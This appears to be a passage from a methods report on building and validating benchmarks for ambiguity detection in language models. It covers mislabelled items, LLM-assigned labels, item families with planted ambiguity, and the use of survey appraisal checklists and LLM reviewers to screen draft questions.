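Stengel-Eskin and colleagues measured agreement only in pilots, first with two vetted annotators and then with five crowdworkers, and did not expect it to be perfect. They found that once someone has settled on one interpretation, the others become harder to see. They compared this to a Gestalt shift, such as the sudden switch between seeing a duck and seeing a rabbit in the same drawing. One annotator's failure to see an ambiguity is therefore weak evidence that a question is clear.

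### Hidden ambiguity in the unambiguous items

In AmbigNQ, "unambiguous" means that the crowdworkers settled on a single answer. They may have missed another reading, as the designers of the census disability question did. Lee and colleagues changed the label to ambiguous for 15 of the 1,074 questions that AmbigNQ had called unambiguous, or 1.4 percent. The true share of ambiguous questions in that group is probably higher, because they could miss readings too and their criterion ignores readings that lead to the same answer.

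CLAMBER's published examples suggest that it has the same problem as AmbigNQ. One item labelled unambiguous is "What are the tracks in the album or soundtrack called Birds?", but more than one album has that title. Another asks for the top scorer of the UEFA Champions League "of all time", which could mean the men's or the women's competition.

The labels in a third pair of examples seem to be reversed. CLAMBER labels "Matthew bought Joshua a pizza after he asked for more food" as ambiguous about who asked, although most people would probably say Joshua, since he got the pizza. It labels "Matthew made Joshua a square pizza before he submitted the order" as unambiguous, although either man could have submitted the order. A few examples can't show how common such errors are, but asking a dozen people who "he" refers to would settle these two.

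Errors of this kind inflate the measured false-alarm rate most for the models that detect ambiguity best. Suppose a benchmark labels 1,000 items unambiguous, but 100 of them are as ambiguous as the question about Ana's meetings. Model A flags 80 percent of ambiguous items and 5 percent of clear ones. Model B flags 20 percent of ambiguous items and 8 percent of clear ones, so Model A is better on both.

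| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the 900 clear items | 45 | 72 |
| Reports on the 100 hidden ambiguous items | 80 | 20 |
| Total counted as false alarms | 125 | 92 |
| Measured false-alarm rate | 12.5% | 9.2% |
| True false-alarm rate | 5% | 8% |

The measured rates put the models in the wrong order because the key counts the 80 ambiguities Model A correctly found as false alarms. If h is the share of hidden ambiguous items, f the true false-alarm rate and d the detection rate, the measured rate is (1 − h)f + hd. For these two models, the order reverses once h exceeds about 4.8 percent, so a rate of 1.4 percent, as in the AmbigNQ audit, would not reverse it. But two authors checked 400 CLAMBER items and judged 7.6 percent of the labels wrong. If the items labelled unambiguous had errors at that rate, and all the errors were hidden ambiguities, the less capable model would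 appear to raise fewer false alarms.

An evaluator can correct much of this without relabelling the whole benchmark. They can collect every item labelled unambiguous that any of the models reported as ambiguous, and ask people how they read it. In the example, this would show that 80 of Model A's 125 apparent false alarms were correct. The evaluator can also check a random sample of the items labelled unambiguous, since all the models may miss the same reading. If 60 randomly chosen items are all clear, the evaluator can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the items labelled unambiguous are mislabelled.

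The visual dataset can't supply control items. Crowdworkers passed over 942 of the 1,249 questions they saw, but those questions may still be ambiguous. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had chosen the questions because people's answers to them fell into separate groups, and usually only one person decided whether to pass over a question. The researchers also say that their annotations favour precision over completeness, so they don't claim to have found every ambiguous question.

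### Labels from a language model

Language models now supply some of the labels too. GPT-4 wrote both the ambiguous and the unambiguous questions in CLAMBER's category for words with several meanings, and it assigned the first labels to the Dolly instructions. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) supplied the reference clarifying questions for the AmbigNQ items. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, drafted those questions, and researchers revised them where necessary. People checked the output in each case, but they were reviewing labels and questions that a model had produced first.

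Huang and colleagues relied on a model more heavily. They wanted to know how many questions in ordinary question-answering benchmarks are underspecified, meaning that nobody could settle the interpretation without more context. This covers ambiguous references, missing details and vague standards such as "best". They tested ten language models on 855 already labelled questions from CLAMBER and two other datasets, and picked Qwen3-4B, a small open model that got 71 percent right. It got 77 percent right on another 150 questions, which an author trained in linguistics had labelled by hand.

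The model then classified 3,824 questions from four benchmarks. It labeled as underspecified 15.9 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 53.4 percent of those in FRAMES, whose questions require several steps of research. Many of these labels are wrong. Suppose the classifier is right 77 percent of the time on both underspecified and fully specified questions. It would then flag 23 percent of a benchmark with no underspecified questions at all, which is more than it flagged in TriviaQA. The TriviaQA figure therefore doesn't establish that the benchmark has any underspecified questions, although the classifier's error rate on quiz questions must be lower than 23 percent. For FRAMES, the same assumption gives 0.77π + 0.23(1 − π) = 0.534, where π is the true share, so π is about 56 percent. The FRAMES figure is more believable than the TriviaQA figure, but only if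 the classifier's errors on FRAMES resemble those on the 150 test questions.

Some of the classifier's explanations are also doubtful. One TriviaQA question asks who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride", wrongly treating two pieces, the first by Mendelssohn and the second by Wagner, as one. The classifier flagged the question, but one of the readings it proposed was a song from a 1935 film of *The Wizard of Oz*, although the famous film came out in 1939.

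Huang and colleagues next tested whether underspecification was causing wrong answers. They had two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite the flagged questions to make them specific, and gave each rewriter the benchmark's correct answer and the classifier's reasoning. The other model then answered the rewritten question, and the researchers scored how closely its wording matched the correct answer, from 0 to 100. Scores rose by 8 to 20 points in seven of eight comparisons. GPT-4o's score on Google questions, for example, rose from 37.0 to 57.3. In the eighth comparison, Gemini's score on TriviaQA fell from 76.0 to 74.4.

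Huang and colleagues conclude that many of the errors come more from unclear questions than from the models' limitations. This is plausible, but a rewriter that knows the answer can also add helpful clues. They checked for the most obvious kind of clue, words copied from the answer, and found little overlap. That check would not catch an added date or place that made the answer easier to find. A fairer comparison would have had the same models rewrite questions that were already clear, to see how much extra detail helps when there is no ambiguity to remove. People also did not review the rewrites thoroughly. The 150 hand-labelled questions were used to test the classifier, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a full human review could have kept some rewrites from becoming too easy.

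*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) used the same method to label TriviaQA, and cites the earlier check against human judgments as validation. Systems trained to predict ambiguity labels scored 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigNQ's human labels and about 0.62 on the Qwen model's labels for TriviaQA, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The questions also differ, so the labels may not be the only reason for the gap. But anyone who reuses the TriviaQA labels to evaluate a model will partly be measuring how closely it agrees with the Qwen model.

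### Clues that give the label away

A model can also score well on a benchmark by recognising where an item came from. This could work on QUIREQA, whose four sources have very different proportions of ambiguous queries.

| Source | Ambiguous | Unambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| ORCAS (web searches) | 1,514 | 97 |
| AmbigNQ | 414 | 1,265 |
| AmbER (names that several people or things share) | 317 | 83 |
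| Dolly | 4 | 1,009 |

Guessing the more common label for each query's source would be right 87 percent of the time in QUIREQA. A model doesn't see the source, but broken web searches such as "what is the" are easy to tell apart from Dolly's complete instructions. These broken searches make up two thirds of the ambiguous queries. Lee and colleagues' best detector scored 99.8 on them but 65.9 on well-formed questions such as the one about the capital of Georgia, on a scale from 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Evaluators who reuse QUIREQA should therefore report results for the two groups separately.

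CLAMBER has a more obvious clue in one category, where the ambiguous items are sorting tasks with two possible rules. The template for these items begins by saying that the category is "either" one "or" the other, while the template for the unambiguous versions names only one. A program could tell the templates apart by searching for "either", without understanding the task.

### Yes-or-no labels

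All five datasets label each item as ambiguous or not, but don't record how many people hold each reading. CLAMBER labels "What is the history of Alcatraz?" ambiguous because a band has the same name as the island, and QUIREQA labels "What does Billy Preston play?" ambiguous because a musician and a basketball player share that name. If 98 percent of people who ask about Alcatraz mean the island, reading divergence is about 0.04, compared with 0.54 for the calendar item. The label is the same for both, so a model loses as much credit for answering the Alcatraz question without comment as for overlooking an even split.

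Staliūnaitė and colleagues found some indirect evidence that grades are more informative than yes-or-no labels. They built systems that predict when a language model will answer a question wrongly, and gave some of them yes-or-no ambiguity labels and others an estimated probability that the question was ambiguous. The systems with probabilities often did as well or better, and Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a continuous score carries a more useful signal. However, the probabilities came from measures of the model's own uncertainty, so they may also reflect how hard a question is. The labels also worked much better than the probabilities on a small set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence.

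### Recovering readings from answers

None of the five datasets was labelled by asking people what they took an item to mean before showing them any alternatives. The visual questions come closest, because up to ten people had already answered each one for an earlier dataset. When asked what kind of flowers a picture showed, some had named a species, such as "daisy", and others had given a colour, such as "purple". A crowdworker saw all the answers and decided whether they addressed different questions. If so, the worker grouped them and reworded the question for each group, for example as "What species of flowers are these?" The final dataset has 241 ambiguous questions and 629 rewordings.

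The groups were fairly reproducible. In the pilots, annotators' groupings scored 92 and 88 out of 100 for overlap, compared with about 76 for putting all the answers in one group. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested 100 of the rewordings by showing people a question with an answer from either the matching group or a different one, and asking whether the answer was appropriate. People accepted both kinds of answer to the original questions at about the same rate, but they accepted the matching answer much more often after the rewording. This supports the groupings, although the crowdworkers were still inferring what others had understood, so nobody would have found out if "purple" came from someone who thought the question was about the vase.

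This approach works for the flowers because the answers show which reading each person had. It would work less well for the calendar item, where people with different readings can give the same count. To reuse those answers, an evaluator would have to ask the people who gave them which days they counted.

The existing sets are most useful as a supply of candidate questions that the evaluator can put to people. They are a poor source of questions like the one about Ana. Lee and colleagues deliberately excluded queries that depend on who is asking, such as "What's my IP address?", and most whose answers change over time. An evaluator will probably have to write new items for an assistant that works with a user's own files and dates.

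## Writing sets of items with planted ambiguity

An evaluator can write each new item in several versions, called an item family, that differ in how ambiguous they are and in as little else as possible. Suppose a model reports ambiguity when a user asks how many meetings Ana attended "last week". It may do so because the phrase can mean two periods, or because it reports ambiguity for any question about a calendar. The evaluator can tell which by replacing "last week" with exact dates and asking the question again about the same file. Comparing the ambiguous question with an unrelated clear one would not show which explanation is right.

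The writer planted the ambiguity in these versions on purpose, expecting people to disagree about what they mean. The grade the writer gives a version is therefore a prediction until the version is tested on people.

### Survey faults as writing operations

Survey researchers keep lists of wording faults to remove from their questions. An evaluator can use the same lists to introduce one fault into a clear request. Most of the faults below come from *Question Appraisal System QAS-99* (Willis and Lessler, 1999), a checklist for reviewing draft questions. The examples are invented requests to an office assistant.

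| Operation | Clear version | Ambiguous version | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a term undefined | Send the agenda to everyone who reports to Ana. | Send the agenda to Ana's team. | The people who report to her, or the people on her project |
| Remove the reference period | How many days of leave has Ana taken since 1 January? | How many days of leave has Ana taken? | This year, or since she joined |
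| Make "you" unclear | Answer Ben's message: "Is your whole team free on Friday?" | Answer Ben's message: "Are you free on Friday?" | The user, or the user's team |
| Ask two questions at once (double-barrelled) | On which of these days is Ana free, Monday or Tuesday? | Is Ana free on Monday or Tuesday? | Whether she is free on either day, or which day she is free |
| Make the options overlap | Mark each meeting short (under 30 minutes) or long (30 minutes or more). | Mark each meeting short (up to 30 minutes) or long (30 minutes or more). | A 30-minute meeting is short, or it is long |
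| Remove the scope | How many people in the London office are on leave today? | How many people are on leave today? | The user's own office, or the whole company |

Familiar words are good candidates for the first operation. When Campanelli and colleagues tested the phrase "looking for work", 61 percent of respondents did not count talking to friends and relatives about jobs, which the official definition includes. More than a third counted reading newspaper advertisements, which the definition excludes.

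The clear version of an item should give the dates of its reference period. Willis and Lessler note that people may take "the past year" to mean the last calendar year, the time since 1 January or the last 365 days. Stating a number of weeks can be ambiguous too. Rothgeb's participants took "the last 4 weeks" to mean, among other things, the past month, the past three weeks and the four weeks before the interview. *Attachment J-CPS COVID Questions Cognitive Testing Results* reports on interviews for the US government's monthly employment survey, in which two participants asked when a four-week period began. It suggests wording that gives the dates of the Sunday on which the period starts and the Saturday on which it ends.

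Other faults on the checklist make a question difficult without giving it a second reading. One example, a question about what proportion of a working week someone spends walking, sitting and standing, is hard mainly because of the arithmetic. Double-barrelled questions are a borderline case. People may understand "Have Ana and Ben replied?" in the same way and still be unable to answer yes or no if only Ana has. An evaluator should use this operation only where the wording leads to different readings, as in the table.

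### Building a context that supports both readings

Some sentence structures allow two readings whatever the topic. An item writer can start from one of these and build a context in which both readings make sense and give different answers. Saparina and Lapata did this for questions about databases. In one of their requests, "Show the writers and editors on a work-for-hire", the phrase "on a work-for-hire" may describe both groups or only the editors. If every screenwriter in the database had a work-for-hire contract, both readings would return the same people. Each database of this kind therefore needs some screenwriters with the contract and some without, and the same for editors.

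They had a language model propose suitable situations, such as gyms that share a class, and kept 881 of its 1,883 proposals after checking them by hand. The model then filled in the tables, and the researchers discarded databases that looked unnatural, leaving 846. Annotators who knew the database language SQL wrote 1,277 ambiguous questions and 2,965 rewordings, each expressing one reading. The researchers ran each reading's query to confirm that it returned something and that the results differed between readings.

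This gives an evaluator close control over the answers. The rewordings are also good candidates for clear versions, since they use the same database. One rewording of "What activities does each gym offer?" is "For each gym, show me the classes there." However, Saparina and Lapata acknowledge that some rewordings may be unclear or unnaturally explicit, so people still have to read them before using them as control items.

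People may not hold both of the readings that a structure allows. Most people would probably read the gym question as asking for each gym's own list, and few would think of the classes that all the gyms share. One language model in the study, Llama 3-70B, applied "on a work-for-hire" and similar phrases to both groups in about 98 percent of its correct answers to such questions. A model's preferences are weak evidence about people's, but if people split 98 to 2, reading divergence would be only 0.04.

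The same method can produce a family without changing the wording. Saparina and Lapata suggest altering a database so that it helps clarify a previously ambiguous question. If each gym offered entirely different classes, for example, the reading about shared classes would return an empty list and would probably occur to even fewer people.

### Deleting details from a complete request

A writer can also begin with a complete request and remove part of it. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) based their deletions on what users leave out. For two weeks, three junior researchers used a deep research agent, an AI system that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. They reworded each query until the answer satisfied them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information that the initial one lacked. Of those 176 initial queries, 45 percent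 lacked scope, such as a place or period, 37 percent lacked precise terminology, and 33 percent lacked preferences about the answer.

Wen and colleagues then had a language model remove or blur each kind of information in queries from three benchmarks, and produce a version of each query with everything removed. They scored the agents' reports from 0 to 1 against the needs expressed in the original query. On one benchmark, ResearchQA, the agent DR Tulu averaged 0.79 with complete queries, 0.69 without preferences, 0.62 without scope, 0.57 with blurred terminology and 0.29 with everything removed. Across all agents and benchmarks, removing everything lowered scores by 26 to 65 percent. On another benchmark, seven of nine comparisons for single deletions showed no statistically significant change.

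Several deletions seem to do much more damage than one, but this comparison is imprecise. The ResearchQA questions yielded 539 versions with one kind of information removed and 499 with everything removed, so each question had only about one kind to remove. When removing everything, the model was also told to remove "all the important details", so it probably cut more of each kind. To isolate the effect of the number of deletions, an evaluator would have to remove details from the same request one at a time.

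On the same benchmark, the graded versions did affect how often one agent, GPT-5.4 with search tools, asked for clarification. It never asked when only preferences were missing, but it asked in 2 percent of runs when the scope was missing, 10 percent when terminology was blurred, and 18 percent when everything was removed. Comparing only complete and incomplete queries would not have shown this pattern.

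Some deletions did not lower DR Tulu's score. It stayed at 1 when a question about treating "moderate-to-severe" eczema with methotrexate no longer gave the severity. It rose from 0.59 to 0.84 when "sodium hydroxide" became "a base" and "zeolite" became "a mineral adsorbent" in another question. But it fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when a question about bleeding after a tonsillectomy became one about bleeding in general, and DR Tulu's new report dealt largely with bleeding from the lungs.

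These scores measure how well a report served the original query, not how people read the shortened one. Most people might well take the shortened tonsillectomy question to be about bleeding in general, which would be a single, broader reading. Deletion reliably leaves a detail missing, but it produces a second reading only when people fill the gap in different ways. Deletion therefore suits a test of clarifying questions better than one in which a model lists readings.

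The main advantage of planting ambiguity is that the evaluator knows what the complete request was. In *ODUTQA-MDC*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed details such as the city from 25,105 questions about property and finance, and replaced some column names with vague phrases. They recorded everything they removed so that a simulated user could supply it when a model asked. A language model then paraphrased the questions under an instruction not to use the removed column names, which it might otherwise have restored.

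The record is not a list of readings, though. Wang and colleagues replaced "green coverage ratio" with "how is the environment?", which people could just as easily take as a question about noise or air quality. They also planted misspelt names and nonexistent combinations of city and district, which a model should notice but which are errors rather than ambiguities.

### Rewriting a request by type of ambiguity

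A writer can instead keep all of a request's content and reword it to introduce a chosen type of ambiguity. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for programming tasks in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*. Their benchmark, Orchid, contains 1,304 tasks, each with an original description and four rewritten ones. Each rewrite contains a word with two meanings, an unclear grammatical structure or a phrase with two meanings, or leaves out a detail.

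One language model wrote each version, and the same model in a different role judged whether the ambiguity was natural and would change the program. If the version failed, the process repeated up to five times. The model then listed the possible readings. People checked all 1,312 rewrites for 328 of the tasks, which took over 246 hours including revisions, or about 11 minutes each. They did not individually check the other 3,904 rewrites.

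Some of the results are convincing, such as the instruction to "remove duplicate occurrences" from the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5. It may mean keeping one copy of each number, which leaves 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or dropping every number that appears more than once, which leaves 1, 3, 5.

Another example shows how a writer can plant an ambiguity that nobody perceives. The description asks for "the product of the digits" of a number. Yang and colleagues give two readings, multiplying all the digits or only the odd ones. For 3526, the answers are 180 and 15. The original task evidently specified odd digits, but someone who saw only the rewrite would have no reason to think of them. The people who checked the rewrites compared each one with its original, so they already knew the intended reading. A better check would use people who have never seen the original.

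This problem also affects how to interpret the models' scores. On average, the share of programs that passed their tests fell by 7.2 percentage points after rewriting. But Yang and colleagues reused the original tests, so a program that multiplied all the digits would fail even though it followed the rewritten description. They also compared several programs that a model wrote for the same description. For the tasks from one source, 28 percent of pairs of GPT-4's programs behaved differently after rewriting, up from 14 percent before. This suggests that the rewrites made the tasks less definite for the model, though its programs already varied without any planted ambiguity.

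Orchid's originals may not all be clear either. When Yang and colleagues asked Claude 3.5, a 2024 model, whether descriptions were ambiguous, it flagged nearly all of the rewrites, but only about half of the descriptions it flagged were rewrites, so it must have flagged nearly all of the originals too. Yang and colleagues attribute this to over-detection, which probably explains most of it. But some originals may have second readings, so an evaluator should test the clear version of each family as carefully as the ambiguous ones.

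### Keeping clues out and both readings open

Planting ambiguity usually changes the length of a request. Deletion makes it shorter, and replacing "last week" with dates lengthens the question about Ana from 8 words to 14. A model could then do well by treating long, precise requests as clear, without considering how people might read them. Padding the short version would create a different clue. A better fix is to include other families in which the longer version is ambiguous. "How many meetings did Ana attend between Monday 2 March and Friday 6 March?" has full dates, but people may disagree about whether it includes the Friday. "How many meetings did Ana attend yesterday?" is short and probably clear.

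Odd wording can also give the answer away, because a model might respond to the strange phrasing rather than the ambiguity. Orchid's rewrites were on average only 1 to 3 percent shorter than the originals, but their perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, was 4 to 18 percent higher. The increase was generally largest for rewrites that used a word with two meanings or an unclear grammatical structure. Writers can reduce this risk by starting from requests that people have typed and making the clear versions sound equally casual. The finished set still needs a check for such clues.

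Context can settle an ambiguity that the wording leaves open. If Ana's calendar file covered only 2 to 8 March, or had the title "Last week's meetings", most people would assume the user meant those dates. An earlier message in which the user planned "Monday to Sunday" would have the same effect. A remark about working hours might suggest Monday to Friday instead. The writer should reread the whole item with each reading in mind and look for anything that makes that reading less likely.

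### A family for the calendar question

The family below has four versions. All of them use a calendar file that runs from 23 February to 13 March and includes other people's meetings, so its dates don't point to one reading. Ana still has two meetings on Tuesday 3 March, one on Friday 6 March and three on Monday 9 March. She has none at weekends, so the count is the same whether people start the week on Sunday or Monday.

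| Version | The user asks on | Question | Ana's replies to invitations | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated | Thursday 12 March | How many meetings did Ana attend from Monday 2 March to Sunday 8 March? | All accepted | 3 |
| Monday | Monday 9 March | How many meetings did Ana attend last week? | All accepted | 3 |
| Thursday | Thursday 12 March | How many meetings did Ana attend last week? | All accepted | 3 or 4 |
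| Thursday, "attend" open | Thursday 12 March | How many meetings did Ana attend last week? | One tentative on each of the three days | 1, 2, 3 or 4 |

Each other version changes one thing in the Thursday version: the wording of the period, the day of the request or Ana's replies. In the Monday version, the user asks in the morning and that day's three meetings are in the afternoon, so Ana can't have attended them yet.

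In the last version, "attend" may cover every meeting on Ana's calendar or only those she accepted. The answer is three or one for the calendar week, and four or two for the past seven days. If only Friday's meeting were tentative, counting all meetings in the calendar week and counting only accepted meetings in the past seven days would both give three. Some people may say that the file doesn't show whether Ana went to the tentative meetings. The evaluator should record that response separately, because it concerns a missing fact rather than a second reading.

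To predict the grades, suppose people interpret "last week" in the same proportions as before: 60 percent as Monday to Sunday, 30 percent as the past seven days and 10 percent as Monday to Friday. The first two readings coincide on Monday 9 March, so this family needs a grouping rule that compares readings only on the day of the request. Two readings are the same if they select the same dates and the same meetings on that day. The Monday version then has one reading with 90 percent of people and another with 10 percent, so its reading divergence is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. The earlier rule, which compares readings on any day, gave 0.54.

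For the last version, suppose also that 80 percent of people would count only accepted meetings, whichever period they have in mind. Two people choose the same period with probability 0.46 and interpret "attend" the same way with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. They agree on both with probability 0.46 × 0.68 = 0.31, so reading divergence is 0.69.

| Version | Predicted reading divergence | Predicted divergence over answers |
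|---|---|---|
| Dated | 0 | 0 |
| Monday | 0.18 | 0 |
| Thursday | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Thursday, "attend" open | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The evaluator should write down this order before testing and treat it as the prediction, since the exact figures depend on invented shares. The evaluator should also give each version to different people, because seeing the dated question may affect how someone interprets the others.

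Several results would refute it. The dated version could not serve as a control item if a noticeable minority chose other dates for it. If people were as divided on Monday as on Thursday, the day of the request would not affect the ambiguity as expected. This could happen if many people took "last week" on a Monday to mean something other than the week that had just ended, such as the week before it. If nearly everyone counted only accepted meetings, leaving "attend" undefined would add almost no ambiguity.

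Small samples can also put the versions in the wrong order by chance. With 60 people per version, the standard error of the difference in reading divergence between the Monday and Thursday versions is about 0.08, and the predicted gap is 0.36. Between the two Thursday versions, the standard error is about 0.06 and the predicted gap is only 0.15, so at least 100 people per version would be safer for that comparison. If a reliable difference goes against the prediction, the evaluator should use the measured grades in the answer key.

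## Screening drafts with experts, checklists and language models

The calendar family alone needs 60 to 100 people for each of its four versions, so it makes sense to look for mistakes in a draft before testing it on people. An expert or a language model can review a draft in minutes and might notice, for example, that Ana's calendar file leaves out the week in question. They can't grade the item, though, because they can't establish how many people hold each reading.

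### The QAS-99 checklist

Willis and Lessler's QAS-99 consists of 27 yes-or-no decisions in eight steps. A "yes" marks a possible problem, which the reviewer describes in a note. The steps cover reading the question aloud (three decisions), instructions (two), clarity (four), assumptions (three), knowledge and memory (four), sensitivity and bias (three), response categories (seven) and anything else (one).

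Most of these decisions have little to do with whether people read a question differently. Some concern forgetting, mental arithmetic or embarrassment, and the first three assume that an interviewer will read the question out. The most useful ones for a request to an assistant are three of the clarity decisions and the one on double-barrelled questions. The table applies these four to the last version of the calendar family, in which Ana has only tentatively accepted some meetings.

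| Decision | What the reviewer looks for | Note on the calendar item |
|---|---|---|
| 3b, technical terms | Specialist terms that are undefined or unclear | None |
| 3c, vague | More than one way to interpret the question, or to decide what it includes | Does "attend" cover meetings that Ana accepted tentatively? |
| 3d, reference periods | A period that is missing, unclear or contradictory | Is "last week" Monday to Sunday, or the past seven days? |
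| 4c, double-barrelled | Two or more questions in one | None |

The checks for vague (7d) and overlapping (7e) response categories also matter when a request supplies options, such as "short" and "long" meetings.

Decision 3c applies both when a question has two interpretations and when it gives too little information. One of Willis and Lessler's examples of missing information asks whether people would support higher cigarette taxes to pay for cancer prevention, without saying how much higher. Because a "yes" can mean either problem, the reviewer's note is more useful to an evaluator. If the note names two readings, an interviewer can ask people about both.

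Willis and Lessler want reviewers to "err on the side of finding a problem", and they expect few questions to go unflagged. This is sensible advice for a survey designer, who loses little by rewording a question that was already clear, but it suits an evaluator less well. Items that look doubtful to a reviewer but that people all read the same way make the best controls, because a model might wrongly report ambiguity in them. An evaluator who rejected every flagged control would be left with items so plain that hardly any model would report ambiguity in them.

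Willis and Lessler acknowledge that reviewers rely only on their own experience and judgment, and that later pretesting must confirm or refute the problems they flag. Researchers often skip that testing. Hinck, King and colleagues (2026) note in *Where's the Evidence that Respondents Understand Your Survey Questions?* that survey researchers apply rules for writing clear questions but seldom check the results empirically.

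### How far reviewers agree

Two people can use the same checklist and still report different problems. In *Improving the Question Appraisal System (QAS)* (Schaad, Jans and Scott, 2020), a junior and a senior researcher used a revised version of the checklist to review ten questions from a survey about opioids. They agreed that nine of the ten had some problem, but they marked the same type of problem on only five.

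The codes can exaggerate such differences. On a question about whether the respondent was a college student, the senior researcher marked clarity and assumptions, while the junior one marked response categories and two other steps, but both asked in their notes what "college" was meant to cover. An evaluator with two reviews of the same item should compare the notes before concluding that the reviewers disagree.

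*Survey question evaluation at scale* (Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison. Master's students wrote 118 draft questions for a paper questionnaire and reviewed their own drafts with the QAS-99. An expert with more than 20 years' experience then reviewed all 118, and so did GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. GPT-4's prompt reworded the QAS-99's decisions as direct questions that spelled out what to look for, but included no examples of flawed questions. Two more experts, another novice and a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed 30 of the questions.

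On average, GPT-4 flagged 3.5 problems per question, the students 6.3 and the main expert 12.1. On the 30 shared questions, the second novice, who had written none of them, flagged almost exactly as many problems as the students did, which suggests that the students were not lenient with their own work. The experts differed more from one another, with averages on those 30 questions ranging from 7.3 to 11.3 problems.

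The four clarity decisions matter most here, and reviewers agreed on them less often than on most other parts of the form.

| Reviewers | Questions | Agreement on clarity decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the main expert | 118 | 52% |
| GPT-4 and the three experts | 30 | 56% |
| Claude and the three experts | 30 | 59% |
| The three experts with one another | 30 | 66% |
| GPT-4 and Claude | 30 | 74% |

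Part of the disagreement is about how serious a problem must be to deserve a flag. Across the 118 questions, the main expert answered "yes" to 69 percent of the clarity decisions and GPT-4 to 31 percent. At those rates, they could have agreed on at most 61 percent of decisions, even if the expert had flagged everything GPT-4 did. If both had flagged at random at the same rates, they would have agreed on about 42 percent. They actually agreed on 52 percent, roughly halfway between chance and the maximum.

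The main expert found at least one clarity problem in 116 of the 118 questions, and GPT-4 did so in 96. If an evaluator treated every flag as proof of ambiguity, the expert's review would leave two possible control items and GPT-4's would leave 22. The questions were students' drafts, so many probably did need work, but a verdict that applies to nearly every question can't separate ambiguous items from clear ones.

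Agreement between two models does not prove that they are right. The two models agreed with each other more than the experts did, but each flagged only about a third of the clarity decisions. At those rates, they would agree on about 55 percent of decisions by chance alone, mostly because neither flagged a problem. Models trained on much the same text may also overlook the same readings.

The experts' flags can also be wrong. Roberts and colleagues say that the main expert may have flagged too much, and they compared reviewers with one another, not with respondents, so their study can't establish which flagged questions people really interpret in different ways. GPT-4 was much faster, taking less than a minute per question while the experts took about 15. For 400 drafts, that would mean less than seven hours of computing instead of roughly 100 hours of an expert's time.

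### Planted flaws and the effect of the prompt

Another way to test a reviewer is to plant flaws and count how many it finds. In *LLMs for survey pretesting*, Sturgis, Roberts and Robinson (2026) used 20 questions with deliberate flaws and, as controls, seven questions from the European Social Survey. They tried three prompts that had a model simulate a cognitive interview and a simpler prompt that asked for an expert review. A guided version of the simulated interview did best, finding 75 percent of the flaws with few false positives. The simulated interviews and the expert review tended to find different kinds of problem, so Sturgis and colleagues suggest using both.

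The results are encouraging, but the samples are small. If each question had one flaw, a detection rate of 75 percent on 20 questions would be compatible with a true rate from about 51 to 91 percent. The seven controls provide even less evidence about false positives. A reviewer that wrongly flagged a third of all clear questions would still have about a 6 percent chance of flagging none of the seven. The researchers also knew about every flaw they had planted, so the results may not extend to ambiguities that no writer has thought of, which are the most troublesome kind.

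Performance also depended heavily on the prompt and the model. Structured prompts that worked well with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, did poorly with the one proprietary model in the study. The open-weight models found more of the flaws but were much worse at telling flawed questions from good ones. A detection rate from one set-up is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another, so an evaluator should try a screening prompt on a few items that people have already interpreted before running it on hundreds of drafts.

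Language models can give inconsistent or incorrect feedback on draft questions. In *ChatGPTest*, Olivos and Liu (2024) prompted GPT-4 several times about one student's question on how often people do "activities within natural environments (such as parks and gardens)". The first prompt produced a query about what "activities" meant. When they added a sentence about the aim of the study, that query was replaced by a request for examples of natural environments, which the question already gave. GPT-4 also wrongly flagged an overlap between "1-2 days a week" and "3-4 days a week".

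In a second test, GPT-4 changed "4 weeks" to "past month" when rewording a question about pain. Olivos and Liu point out that this can make the question more ambiguous, since it could mean the previous calendar month or the past 30 days. If a model rewrites an item, the evaluator should treat the result as a new draft.

The wording of a prompt can also lead a model to report ambiguity in almost any question. Metheney and Yehle (2025), in *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement*, gave 262 survey questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked for up to five features that could lead people to interpret each one differently. In 98 percent of cases, at least one of the replies described a vague term. Metheney and Yehle concluded that they had defined the vague-term category too broadly to learn anything from it. The prompt probably contributed too, because it asked what could cause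 different interpretations, and almost any word could be vague to someone.

Some replies gave reasons why people might answer a question differently, not why they might read it differently. For example, one explained that people who work in technology might have a different view of science. Of the replies that fitted none of the researchers' categories, 41 percent were of this kind. They usually came near the end of a list, which suggests that the models added them to reach five items. Another comment was that a question assumed nobody had a passport, but the models had not been given the earlier question that sent only people without passports to this one.

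A better prompt for the calendar item would include the date, the calendar file, and instructions to list each reading a colleague might have, with the exact dates it covers. The instructions would also make clear that one reading is an acceptable answer. Someone can then check whether the listed readings differ, which is hard to do with a comment such as "the time period is vague".

### Simulated respondents

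A model can also simulate respondents instead of reviewing the draft. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to simulate each of the 1,271 people who had answered a survey in and around Baltimore in 2025. The model was given each person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions, then answered 22 questions that were new in 2026. The researchers registered its predictions before 1,161 people took the new survey, so the model couldn't have memorised the results.

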